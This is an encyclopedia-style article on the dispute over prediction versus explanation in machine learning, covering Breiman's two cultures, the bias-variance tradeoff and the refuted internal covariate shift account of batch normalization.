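# Prediction versus explanation in machine learning research

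## Predicting, explaining and justifying

Prediction versus explanation is a dispute about method in statistics, machine learning and the sciences that borrow from both. Machine learning means building a computer model by fitting it to examples instead of writing out the rules by hand. Researchers judge a model mainly by how well it predicts data it has not seen, a standard that is easy to apply and hard to dispute. Critics object that a good score does not show why a model succeeds, that researchers tend to make up reasons afterwards, and that a model built only to predict cannot support a scientific claim or a decision about somebody's life. Defenders answer that an explanation nobody has checked against new data has little value, and that a model which predicts well often reflects something real that theorists missed.

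### Terms

Here, a model is a function that takes measurements of a case, such as a patient's blood tests, and returns an output, such as the chance that the patient will die. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) until the outputs come close to the known answers for a set of examples. A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits chance features of those particular examples. So researchers set some data aside before training and use this *held-out data* only to score the result. The statistician Leo Breiman did this in the 1970s for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to work out its structure. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalls training on 25,000 compounds and holding back 5,000. His final model correctly classified 95% of the compounds with chlorine and 95%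 of those without.

*Data leakage* inflates such a score by giving the model information in training that it would not have in real use. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the model's training data and the data it is later used on, and it can make a previously accurate score out of date.

A *prediction* is the output a model gives for a case outside its training data, even if the case is not in the future, such as a label for an old photograph. Physicists often use the word more narrowly, for a surprising consequence of a theory. Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, gives the example of general relativity and the bending of light by gravity. Philosophers also distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating one already known. An *explanation* is an account of why or how an outcome arises. It is usually causal and includes what would change the outcome.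 For example, ice cream sales can help to predict murders because both rise in hot weather, but banning ice cream would not prevent any murders.

*Justification* means reasons that entitle someone to accept or do something, and the reasons needed depend on what is being justified. Engineers who claim that a new training method works for a stated reason can support the claim with an *ablation*, which removes or changes one part of the method to see whether the gain depends on it. A claim about the world, such as that poverty raises the risk of war, needs evidence about causes. A decision about a person, such as whether to send a patient home, needs reasons that hold for that person. A held-out score directly supports only a narrower claim about how often the model errs on similar cases. Using the score to justify anything more requires a further argument. If people add that argument after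 a method has succeeded, and run no test that could have shown it false, it is an *ad hoc justification*.

An *interpretable model* reaches its output in a way a person can follow. The usual example is a short decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions. A *black-box model* is too complex or too secret for anyone to follow. A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Writers define these terms differently. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) use "interpretability" to mean understanding a model's structure and "explainability" to mean connecting what it has learned with existing knowledge of the field. They accept black boxes for some scientific tasks, such as quickly approximating a slow simulation that physicists already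 understand, as long as someone checks where the approximation fails.

### Two cultures of statistics

The modern form of the dispute goes back to Breiman, who left a university post for thirteen years of consulting and came back unhappy with what his colleagues were publishing. *The Two Cultures* (Kass, 2021) describes how much it bothered him in the 1990s that statisticians and computer scientists approached data so differently. Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs into responses. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture assumed a form for the inside of the box, such as a linear regression, estimated its parameters and drew their conclusions from the fitted model. He put 98% of statisticians in this culture. The remaining 2%, along with many people in other fields, treated the inside as unknown, looked for any function that predicted the responses,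 and judged it by its accuracy.

Breiman's complaint against the majority was that conclusions from a fitted model are about the model's mechanism, and apply to nature only if the model resembles nature. He recalled a well-known statistician who regressed faculty salaries on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The gender coefficient was significant at the 5% level, and people took that as strong evidence of discrimination, although the work had focused almost entirely on the model rather than the problem. Breiman also found that the usual checks could miss a wrong model. When he simulated a curved relationship in seven dimensions, standard goodness-of-fit tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme.

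Breiman thought accurate prediction could also help researchers understand their data. His example used records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements for each. Guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the standard medical tool, lowered it to 17.4% and identified variables 7 and 11 as the important ones. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees that vote, lowered it to 12.3% and identified variables 12 and 17 instead. With either of those alone, the forest's error was 14.3%. The two were so closely correlated that each could substitute for the other, so researchers in an earlier analysis had kept selecting one or the other and had trusted neither. Doctors who preferred the regression because they could interpret it would have focused on less useful variables. Breiman therefore advised researchers to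 "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

But "important" in that example means important for predicting. Scrambling the values of variable 12 increases the forest's errors, which doesn't show whether a treatment that changed variable 12 would save anybody. In a comment printed with Breiman's article, Brad Efron asked in what sense any of these variables was important. He also warned that new methods always look better than old ones, because it is easy to put less effort into tuning a dull old method than an exciting new one. That warning still applies, so a fair test needs a decent *benchmark model*, a deliberately simple model for the complex one to beat.

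David Cox, another commentator, granted that a pure black box may be the better choice for short-term economic forecasts or flood warnings. But much prediction, he wrote, is about conditions quite unlike those behind the data, such as how cancer rates in the United States would change if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. That prediction is also a question about causes, and it cannot be tested on held-out data from before the change. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, remembers thinking in 2001 that Breiman was reaching for this distinction between models that describe data and models of the process that generates them, although the word "cause" did not appear.

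Vladimir Vapnik went further than Breiman. He and Alexey Chervonenkis had developed a theory of when a model's success on training data carries over to new data. This depends on the capacity of the family of functions the model comes from, which is roughly how many different patterns that family could fit. Vapnik drew the philosophical lesson that where a great many factors are at work, science should give up explainability in exchange for better prediction. His evidence included a classification problem with few input variables, on which 15,000 examples gave 85–87% accuracy and 500,000 gave 98%. A good rule therefore existed, but a person could not write it down in a few parameters. In *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, Cherkassky argues that nobody can estimate the true model from finite data, but that it is possible to find a good predictive one. He concludes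 that the mathematics leads to instrumentalism, the view that models are tools for predicting and that their truth is irrelevant.

The mathematics shows less than that. It covers only what scientists can learn from a sample, but they also run experiments and use knowledge from elsewhere. It also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which does not hold in Cox's X-ray question.

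*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010), published nine years after Breiman's paper, recast the dispute as a practical distinction between explanatory and predictive modelling. Shmueli defines explanatory modelling as the use of statistical models to test causal hypotheses about theoretical constructs, such as trust or poverty, that are not measured directly. Predictive modelling applies a model or algorithm to data to predict new observations. The two differ at almost every step. An explanatory modeller builds the function from a theory and uses the data to test it, while a predictive modeller builds the function from the data and may not care whether its parts mean anything. Even when they make the same choice, they make it for different reasons. A researcher forecasting the final price of an online auction leaves out the number of bidders because it isn't known at the start. A researcher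 explaining the price may leave it out because the number of bidders and the price influence each other.

Shmueli valued prediction as much as explanation, and she complained that the social sciences confused the two. Among 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals from 1990 to 2006, she and Otto Koppius found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, of which only seven modelled or tested prediction properly. The rest commonly cited how well a model fitted the data it came from, which is not evidence of how well it predicts new cases. She also argued that prediction can help theory by revealing patterns nobody had thought to hypothesise and by letting researchers compare rival theories on equal terms. A strong predictive model also shows roughly how predictable an outcome is, so researchers can compare a theory's predictions with the model's to judge how much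 the theory could still improve. She recommended treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate dimensions and reporting both. Ptolemy's astronomy, for example, guided sailors for centuries despite being wrong about the heavens, while Darwin's theory explains a great deal but is hard to score on held-out data.

### Why a false model can predict better than the true one

One might still expect the true model to predict best. With limited data it often does not. Suppose a researcher fits a model to a sample and uses it to predict new cases. Averaged over the samples that might have turned up, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

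expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of outcomes among cases with identical measurements, and no model using those measurements can remove it. Bias is the gap between the model's average prediction and the true average outcome, and it comes from giving the model the wrong form. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next, and it arises because the researcher estimates the parameters from limited data. According to Shmueli, an explanatory modeller tries to minimise bias, while a predictive modeller minimises the sum of bias² and variance, accepting an increase in one if the other falls by more.

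A small example shows the exchange. Let the truth be

Y = X1 + 0.2·X2 + noise,

where the noise has variance 4 and the two predictors are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One analyst fits the true model and estimates both coefficients from n cases. A second analyst drops X2, in effect assuming that it does nothing, which is false.

Dropping X2 introduces bias. The missing term, 0.2·X2, has an average square of 0.2² × 1 = 0.04, which more data will not reduce. But the second analyst has one fewer coefficient to estimate. With predictors like these, each estimated coefficient has a variance of about 4/n, the noise variance divided by the number of cases, and adds about that much to the prediction error. The true model therefore has an expected error of about 4 + 8/n, and the false one about 4 + 0.04 + 4/n. The two errors are equal when 4/n = 0.04, at n = 100.

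| Cases (n) | Error of the true model | Error of the false model | Better predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 + 0.32 = 4.32 | 4 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 4.20 | the false model |
| 100 | 4 + 0.08 = 4.08 | 4 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 4.08 | neither |
| 400 | 4 + 0.02 = 4.02 | 4 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 4.05 | the true model |

(The figures ignore some small corrections, and an intercept would add the same amount to both columns.)

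Shmueli's appendix gives the general condition for linear regression, which she credits to Wu, Harris and McAuley. For a single omitted predictor with coefficient b and correlation r with the one that stays, the false model wins roughly when

n < noise variance / (b² × (1 − r²)).

Raising the noise variance from 4 to 16 moves the crossover from 100 cases to 400. Doubling the omitted coefficient to 0.4 instead lowers it to 25. If the two predictors correlate at 0.9, as measurements of people sometimes do, the false model predicts better up to about 526 cases.

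Suppose the equation is causal and someone reads the winning model at n = 25 as a description of how the world works. They will conclude that X2 has no effect, when raising it by one unit raises Y by 0.2. If the predictors are correlated, they will also get X1's effect wrong. At a correlation of 0.9, X1's estimated coefficient settles around 1.18 because it includes most of X2's effect. The example also shows that a correct explanation can predict poorly. With independent predictors, the total variance of Y is 5.04, of which 4 is noise, so even someone who knew the true equation exactly could account for only about 21% of the variation.

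Choosing the model that predicts best can still lead to the true one. With 400 cases, the true model has the better held-out score, and the conflict between prediction and truth fades as samples grow, provided the researcher is considering a family of models that contains the true one. That is a lot to assume with data about societies.

### Reading causes off a predictive model

*The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) names the mistake in that example. The fallacy is using a model tuned for prediction to explain a phenomenon without considering what the tuning gave up. Researchers seldom drop variables by hand, as the second analyst did, and instead use regularisation, a family of techniques that shrink coefficients towards zero. One popular version, the LASSO, removes many variables altogether, and it tends to do so whether or not the real causes are few. A researcher who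 then concludes that only a few factors matter may be reporting an assumption built into the software. A variable can also rank high because researchers measured it more precisely than the others.

Equally good models can also describe the same data differently. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and usually many of the resulting equations predict within 1% of the best one but use different variables. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting point, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same held-out error.

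Del Giudice takes his main examples from brain imaging. Models can classify brains as male or female by their anatomy, typically with more than 90% accuracy, or 60–70% after a correction for total brain volume. Luo and colleagues trained such a model, reached 97%, and then concluded that the main differences lie in the frontal and limbic lobes, although their method was biased toward selecting few regions. Eliot and colleagues made the opposite error. They noted that models in different studies relied on different regions, and took this as a challenge to the idea that any fixed set of features separates male from female brains. But models would rely on different regions even if the differences between the sexes were perfectly stable. Either conclusion might be true, but the models are poor evidence for both.

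Using a predictive model in a study of causes is sometimes reasonable, because the fallacy lies in the inference drawn from the model. If an outcome has few causes, the LASSO can find them. Sepehrband and colleagues fitted a predictive model and a conventional one to the same brain data, and by comparing the two they identified some regions worth examining further.

A very large neural network may have both low bias and low variance, because once a model has more parameters than training examples, its variance can start to fall again as it grows, a pattern known as double descent. Del Giudice accepts that such a network may represent the underlying process accurately, but nobody can read the representation. Researchers therefore often train a simple model to imitate the network's outputs and interpret that instead. This kind of post-hoc explanation brings back the earlier problem, because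 several different simple models may imitate the network about equally well.

An interpretable model does not avoid the fallacy either. Breiman showed some Colorado judges a decision tree that predicted delays in criminal cases, and one of its branches split off a District N, where cases took longer. On the way out he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." Breiman told the story to show how readable trees are, but Malik reads it as a warning. The district may have had fewer staff or harder cases, and its name in the tree would then be a stand-in for the real cause. The judge understood the model but still had no grounds for the remark. Malik thinks interpretability does help in one way, because people who know the courts can see the branch and object to it.

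### Computer science plus social data

These problems are most acute in *computational social science*, which uses large digital datasets and computational methods to study people and societies. Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher who moved into the field, argued in 2018 that it is not simply computer science plus social data. Malik cites her account of how she came to see that machine learning was not enough on its own.

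Wallach starts from the different goals of computer scientists and social scientists. She borrows an image from the political scientists Gary King and Dan Hopkins, in which computer scientists look for the needle in the haystack, such as the right web page for a search, and social scientists want to characterise the haystack. Someone looking for the needle doesn't need to know why a model works, so the model can be as complex as the data allow. Someone with a "why" question needs a model whose parts correspond to the explanation being tested. Wallach says that people often build predictive models to replace human reasoning and explanatory models to inform it. For example, a machine that reads postcodes off envelopes replaces human reasoning, while a model of why senators sometimes break with their party is meant to inform a political scientist's reasoning and is useless if the political scientist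 cannot tell what it implies.

The data differ as well. Machine-learning researchers have mostly used large datasets assembled for machine-learning research, while social scientists have mostly used small ones that they collected to answer a particular question. Wallach and Bruce Desmarais tried to get the benefits of both. They asked all 100 county governments in North Carolina for their managers' emails, which counties must disclose under the state's public-records law, and ran the requests as a randomised experiment. Counties that heard their peers had already complied were quicker to acknowledge the request, on average, and more likely to fulfil it. The pair obtained over half a million emails from 25 counties, as well as a causal finding that they could not have reached by prediction from the emails.

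Wallach also worries about who bears a model's errors. A model that is right 95% of the time may make scattered mistakes, or it may be perfect for 90% of people and right only half the time for the rest. She concludes that work on social data needs detailed error analysis, honest statements of uncertainty, social scientists on the team, and interpretable models even when the aim is only to predict.

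That last demand is the most open to challenge. Breiman would have said that doctors could learn more from the hepatitis forest than from the readable regression, and some researchers now propose combining prediction and explanation within one study. But a case that Malik reports illustrates Wallach's worry. An Argentine politician, arguing against legal abortion, praised a system that supposedly used a girl's name and address to predict, five or six years ahead, that she was "86% predestined" to become pregnant as a teenager. The politician presented a correlation across many girls, whatever exactly it measured, as the fate of one girl.

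Interpretability is also supposed to help with *shortcuts*, features of a dataset that let a model score well but have little to do with what it is meant to detect. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, mentions models that sort medical images into cancer and non-cancer using non-medical information in the picture. Held-out images from the same source contain the same information, so the score does not reveal the problem and someone has to look for it. Ratti does not think this takes science out of human control, because scientists still control other parts of the process even when the learned model is opaque.

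### The critique as six claims

The case against judging research mainly by prediction, stated so that evidence can count for or against it, comes to this:

1. When a new machine-learning method raises a held-out score, the reason its inventors give is often an ad hoc justification. This would be wrong if such reasons usually survived ablations and other tests designed to break them.
2. Held-out scores often overstate how well a model predicts, because of data leakage, shortcuts or a neglected benchmark model. This would be wrong if the scores generally held up when other people repeated the work with more care.
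3. On data about people and societies, a black-box model often predicts little better than a simple interpretable one, so the sacrifice of understanding buys very little. Large and lasting gains over a good benchmark model would count against it.
4. Accuracy alone does not justify a decision about a person, and a post-hoc explanation does not make up the difference. The opposing view is that accuracy is what protects people, and that an interpretable model which makes more mistakes does them more harm.
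5. A model that predicts behaviour or events well does not thereby justify a claim about their causes. Evidence against this would be predictive models that, with no further study, reliably got right what happens when somebody intervenes.
6. A field that rewards prediction will learn little about why things happen. Breiman's advice implies the reverse, and he would be right if accurate black boxes regularly led researchers to explanations that then passed tests of their own.

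## Batch normalization: an explanation that failed its test

Batch normalization is a calculation that engineers insert between the layers of a neural network to make it train faster. It illustrates the first of the six claims, that inventors' reasons for a gain are often ad hoc justifications. The method clearly works, but three years after its inventors explained why, an experiment contradicted their explanation.

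A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function (the nonlinearity). The resulting numbers are called activations. At each training step, the software runs a small group of examples (a mini-batch) through the network, measures the error (the loss) and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It then moves all the weights a short distance in the opposite direction, with the learning rate setting how far. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low, and the weights can grow without limit if it is too high.

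### The method and what it gained

The method comes from Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, and it treats each activation separately. For one activation and a mini-batch of m examples, the calculation is:

1. Take the mean of the m values, μ = (x1 + … + xm) / m.
2. Take their variance σ², which is the average of (x − μ)².
3. Normalise each value: z = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
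4. Rescale the result: y = γ·z + β.

Training adjusts γ and β along with the weights. They can take values that undo step 3, so the network can still represent everything it could before.

Suppose an activation takes the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four examples. The mean is 5 and the variance is 5, so step 3 gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an update to the earlier layers then changes the raw values to 14, 18, 22 and 26, the mean and variance both become 20, and step 3 gives the same four numbers. After training, fixed averages replace the mini-batch's mean and variance, so the output for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

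Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalization on the image classifier Inception, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Without it, Inception took 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy on held-out photographs.

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalization only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
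| With batch normalization, 5 times the learning rate and six other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

By averaging the outputs of six such networks, they beat the best published result on ImageNet and the estimated accuracy of human raters.

The abstract's figure of "14 times fewer training steps" comes from the third row of the table. Batch normalization alone cut the steps by a factor of about 2.3. The remaining factor of about 6 came with seven other changes, including a higher learning rate, weaker penalties on large weights and more thorough shuffling of the examples. The shuffling by itself added about 1% to accuracy. The table is therefore a partial ablation, since it isolates the effect of batch normalization but not that of each other change.

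Even a fuller ablation could not have divided all the credit among the individual changes. When Ioffe and Szegedy trained the original Inception at five times its learning rate, its parameters overflowed the computer's number format. The higher rate worked only with batch normalization, so some of the gain came from combining the two. Removing parts one at a time shows which ones a method needs, but it cannot divide a gain that depends on a combination.

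### Internal covariate shift

In statistics, *covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. Ioffe and Szegedy applied the idea to layers inside a network. A late layer takes its inputs from earlier layers, which change at every training step, so it has to keep adjusting to a new distribution. They called this *internal covariate shift*, defined as the change in the distribution of a network's activations caused by the change in its parameters during training. Batch normalization holds each activation's mean and variance steady, which they argued reduces the shift and so speeds up training.

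The explanation sounds plausible but is hard to test as written. A distribution can change in its mean, its spread, its shape or its relation to other activations, and the definition of internal covariate shift does not specify which of these matters or how to combine thousands of activations into one figure. It also does not specify how much a given amount of shift should slow training. If someone had measured the shift and found no link with training, a defender could have proposed another measure.

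The direct evidence was thin. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and plotted how the distribution of one "typical" activation in its last hidden layer changed during training. The distribution was steadier in the normalized network than in the plain one, and the normalized network was also more accurate. But adding normalization had changed both the stability and the accuracy, so the comparison couldn't show that one caused the other. Ioffe and Szegedy were more careful elsewhere, labelling one idea about gradients a conjecture and leaving the precise effect on gradients for further study.

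Other researchers soon treated the explanation as established. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) credited Ioffe and Szegedy with having "identified an important problem" and offered a new method for solving it.

### Breaking the stability on purpose

An ordinary ablation can't isolate the effect of the stability, because taking out batch normalization also removes everything else the calculation does. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) instead left the calculation in place and destroyed only the stability.

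They trained VGG, a standard image network, with and without batch normalization on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Batch normalization sped up training and raised test accuracy from 80% to 83%. But when they plotted the inputs to individual layers during training, the stability of those inputs differed only slightly between the two networks.

Then they trained a third network with random noise added after each normalization. They redrew the noise's non-zero mean and its spread for every activation at every step, so each layer's input distribution changed each time. This network's activations were less stable than those of the plain network, which had no normalization, but it trained much better than the plain network and almost as well as the normalized one. Adding the same amount of noise to the plain network stopped it from training.

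On Ioffe and Szegedy's account, the noise should have slowed training even if the next normalization layer removed much of it, because the weights in between still received inputs whose distribution jumped at every step. That later normalization may well be why the noisy network coped and the plain one did not.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried to rescue the idea with a better definition. What ought to matter to a layer, they reasoned, is whether changes in earlier layers alter the direction in which its own weights should move. For layer i at a given step they defined

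shift = ‖G − G′‖,

where G is the gradient for layer i's weights before the update, and G′ is the same gradient once all the earlier layers have moved to their new values. If earlier layers change nothing that matters to layer i, the two agree and the shift is zero.

By this measure batch normalization often increased the shift. The starkest result came from a 25-layer network with no nonlinearities, trained on artificial data. The network had almost no shift throughout training without normalization, but it performed far better with normalization, even though G and G′ were then almost uncorrelated. This test refutes the original explanation less strongly than the noise experiment does, because it relies on the testers' own definition of shift, which Ioffe and Szegedy never adopted. Together, though, the two experiments leave no known version of the explanation that both fits the data and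 accounts for the gain.

### What has replaced it

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization smooths the loss surface, the landscape of losses over all possible settings of the weights. On a rough surface the gradient is a poor guide to what lies even a short distance away, so training has to take small steps. They measured how much the gradient changed along the direction of each step, and early in training it was nearly a hundred times more predictable in the normalized network. They also proved a bound for a single layer. With normalization, the squared size of the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs is at most

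(γ² / σ²) × (squared size without normalization − two terms that are never negative).

The two terms are the parts of the gradient that would shift or stretch all the layer's outputs together, and normalization cancels both. The bound is clearly better only if γ is not much larger than σ, and σ tends to be large in practice.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried dividing activations by other measures of their size. These methods made the activations' distributions less stable than in a network without normalization, but helped training about as much as batch normalization did. They concluded that the success of batch normalization might be "somewhat serendipitous".

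Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues gave a different account the same year in *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018). They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. Without batch normalization, they had to cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes through the data instead of 165. When they trained the normalized network at the same low rate, it was no more accurate than the unnormalized one. They concluded that most of the benefit comes from the higher learning rates that normalization permits. Higher learning rates make training noisier, and many researchers think the noise steers it towards solutions that do better on new data.

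They also showed that in a plain deep network, one overlarge update makes the activations grow from layer to layer until the loss explodes, whereas normalization resets their scale at each layer. A single normalization at the very end of the network gave two-thirds of the full improvement in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with internal covariate shift, which was supposed to be a problem at every layer. But Ioffe and Szegedy's paper also contained a better explanation than the one in its title. They listed higher learning rates as a benefit and gave the sound reason that multiplying all of a layer's weights by a constant leaves its normalized output unchanged.

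*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) cast doubt on the smoothness account. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, a step at learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηλ). The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, and above that each step overshoots by more than the last. In the paper's experiments on real networks, the curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there, with or without batch normalization, so the learning rate determined how sharp the loss surface was along the path of training.

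That also accounts for some of the earlier evidence. Santurkar and colleagues had plotted their smoothness measure for VGG at a learning rate of 0.1, and it stayed around 20, or 2/0.1, for both networks. They had found a large difference for the 25-layer network, but over a distance 30 times longer than the steps training actually took. The difference disappeared when measured at the true step length. The 2021 paper found "no evidence" that batch normalization makes the surface smoother along the path, although the longer-range result may help explain why larger steps are safe. These experiments mostly used every training example at each step, on a 5,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, so they don't settle whether the same is true of ordinary training.

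There is still some evidence that batch normalization makes the loss surface smoother away from the training path. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) tried to train networks so that a slice of their loss surface would reproduce a random black-and-white pattern. This was much harder with batch normalization, as one would expect if the surface as a whole were more regular. The ability to use larger learning rates cannot fully explain the faster training, because in the 2021 experiments the normalized network trained faster than the plain one at every learning rate tried.

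Santurkar and colleagues had also proved a lemma stating that batch normalization gives training a better starting point. A later paper is titled *Batch normalization does not improve initialization* (2025). *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes another, unintended effect of batch normalization. Subtracting the mean stops weights from drifting steadily negative, which they otherwise do with some common nonlinearities.

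### Transformers without normalization

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, mostly use relatives of batch normalization. Layer normalization takes its mean and variance across the activations of a single token (a word or piece of a word), and RMSNorm divides by a measure of size without subtracting the mean. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, plotted the outputs of trained layer normalizations against their inputs and found S-shaped curves. About 99% of the values lay on the straight middle part, and the few extreme ones came out squashed. So they replaced each normalization with a fixed S-shaped function,

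DyT(x) = γ·tanh(αx) + β,

which they named Dynamic Tanh. Training adjusts α, γ and β, but the function computes no means or variances of anything.

A large image transformer scored 83.6% on ImageNet with Dynamic Tanh and 83.1% with layer normalization. Language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters had the same average score on 15 tasks with either method, and their training losses differed by at most 0.01. The largest image generator tested was slightly worse with Dynamic Tanh. These results remove one more reason to think that a network needs its activations held at a fixed mean and variance. None of these models used batch normalization, so the results do not test it directly.

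Zhu and colleagues suggest that normalization is important because it squashes extreme values, and *SCALAR* (2025) repeats the suggestion, hedged with "might be". But they chose their substitute, Dynamic Tanh, because it resembles layer normalization, and *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives it from RMSNorm. Its success shows that computing statistics is unnecessary, but not which of the properties it shares with normalization is responsible. Testing the suggestion would require disrupting the squashing while keeping the other properties intact, as the noise experiment did for stability.

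Some recent textbooks still teach the original explanation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) says that batch normalization is there to resolve internal covariate shift, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) says that without it, later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target". *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) is better because it gives both the shift and the smoothness accounts, but it describes them as complementary, which gives the shift account too much credit.

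### Four troubling trends

Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes four habits they believed were spreading in the field. Its opening example is batch normalization.

The first is presenting speculation as explanation. Lipton and Steinhardt note that Ioffe and Szegedy never specify how to measure the supposed change in the distribution of activations. They quote a later paper that calls it well known that deep networks are difficult to train "due to the internal-covariate-shift problem". They don't object to speculation that readers can recognise. The paper that introduced dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, contains a long speculation about sexual reproduction, but confines it to a section headed "Motivation". They also praise a guide to training networks in which Yoshua Bengio tells readers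 that his recommendations "should be challenged".

Another habit is failing to identify the source of a gain. Researchers propose several changes at once and publish the total improvement, when one change, or just better tuning, may account for all of it. Lipton and Steinhardt cite Melis and colleagues, who found that a string of published improvements in language models came from tuning, not from the new designs credited with them. When the designs were tuned equally, one that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. Efron had warned Breiman about this in 2001.

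They call the third habit *mathiness*, the economist Paul Romer's term for mathematics that impresses readers without supporting the claim. The paper that introduced Adam, a very widely used training algorithm, included a convergence theorem, but the theorem covered a simpler class of problems than the problems the paper was about, and its proof later turned out to be wrong. The last habit is misuse of language, and batch normalization is again an example. Ioffe and Szegedy used "covariate shift" to mean any change in the inputs, which is looser than the statisticians' definition. By 2018 their paper was the first Google Scholar result for the term.

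Lipton and Steinhardt also criticize their own work. Steinhardt had written that high-dimensional data give an attacker more room to construct attacks, without running an experiment on the effect of dimension. In another paper, he had included a theorem that had little to do with the proposed algorithm. Lipton had misused the term "generative model", and he recalls that an experienced colleague told him early on that a paper needed more equations to get past reviewers. They thank Sergey Ioffe for comments on their draft.

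Lipton and Steinhardt recommend asking what worked and why, as well as how well it worked. They recommend ablations, but say that an ablation is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method and can take too much computing. Analysing errors can show more. In one reading-comprehension test built from news stories, a careful study found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% needed several, so high scores were poor evidence of comprehension. Lipton and Steinhardt also suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on their own explanation to make a prediction. The internal covariate shift explanation predicts that unstable inputs should slow training, and that prediction failed.

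They take the objections seriously. The 2012 paper that started the deep learning boom combined several techniques without ablations, and some of them later proved unnecessary. But its results were so striking, and its experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. A faster, messier literature may also make more progress overall than a slow, clean one, and the people who invent methods need not be the ones who explain them. They reply that most of the good habits take only a few extra days.

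Lipton and Steinhardt selected their examples, largely from established researchers to avoid singling out students, so the paper cannot establish the word "often" in the first claim. They also say openly that they are speculating when they call these habits a growing trend. Batch normalization doesn't quite fit the definition of an ad hoc justification either. According to Ioffe and Szegedy, the idea of internal covariate shift led them to the method, so they did not make it up afterwards. But as with an ad hoc justification, the method's success was accepted in place of a test of the reason.

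### The alchemy dispute

The quarrel became public in December 2017 at NIPS, the field's leading conference, where Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, won an award for a ten-year-old paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. According to Hutson's *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*, the charge was that researchers do not know why some algorithms work and others fail, and have no rigorous criteria for choosing between designs. Hutson distinguishes this from the problem of irreproducible results. Batch normalization shows the difference, because its benefits are easy to reproduce but its explanation was wrong.

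Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied within days. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the charge insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that working devices have usually come before their theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought the attitude dangerous, and compared staying with methods that have a theory to looking for lost car keys under the street light. The field, he wrote, had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because they were not guaranteed to converge on a solution, despite good evidence that they worked.

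Much of this missed what Rahimi and Recht were asking for. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which they posted after the talk, explains that by rigour they meant better experiments more than new mathematics. They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. They added that one of their examples of a fragile algorithm had turned out to be an ordinary software bug, and that Rahimi, out of nerves, had left out a sentence saying that batch normalization "works amazingly well in practice". In his *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical methods are important and speed everyone up. But he worried about newcomers, to whom the craft looks like magic because experts never break it down into small, testable pieces.

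The history of batch normalization partly supports both sides. Nobody has yet explained why the method works, so if reviewers in 2015 had required an explanation, they would still be holding back a method whose held-out scores correctly showed that it was useful. That supports LeCun, and Breiman's advice to put accuracy first. But the noise experiment needed no new theory, only a standard network, a small dataset and 15,000 training steps. LeCun's history of the telescope does not justify leaving such an experiment undone for three years while other people built methods on the untested explanation. LeCun himself co-wrote the Dynamic Tanh paper, which began with the kind of simple measurement that Rahimi had asked for.

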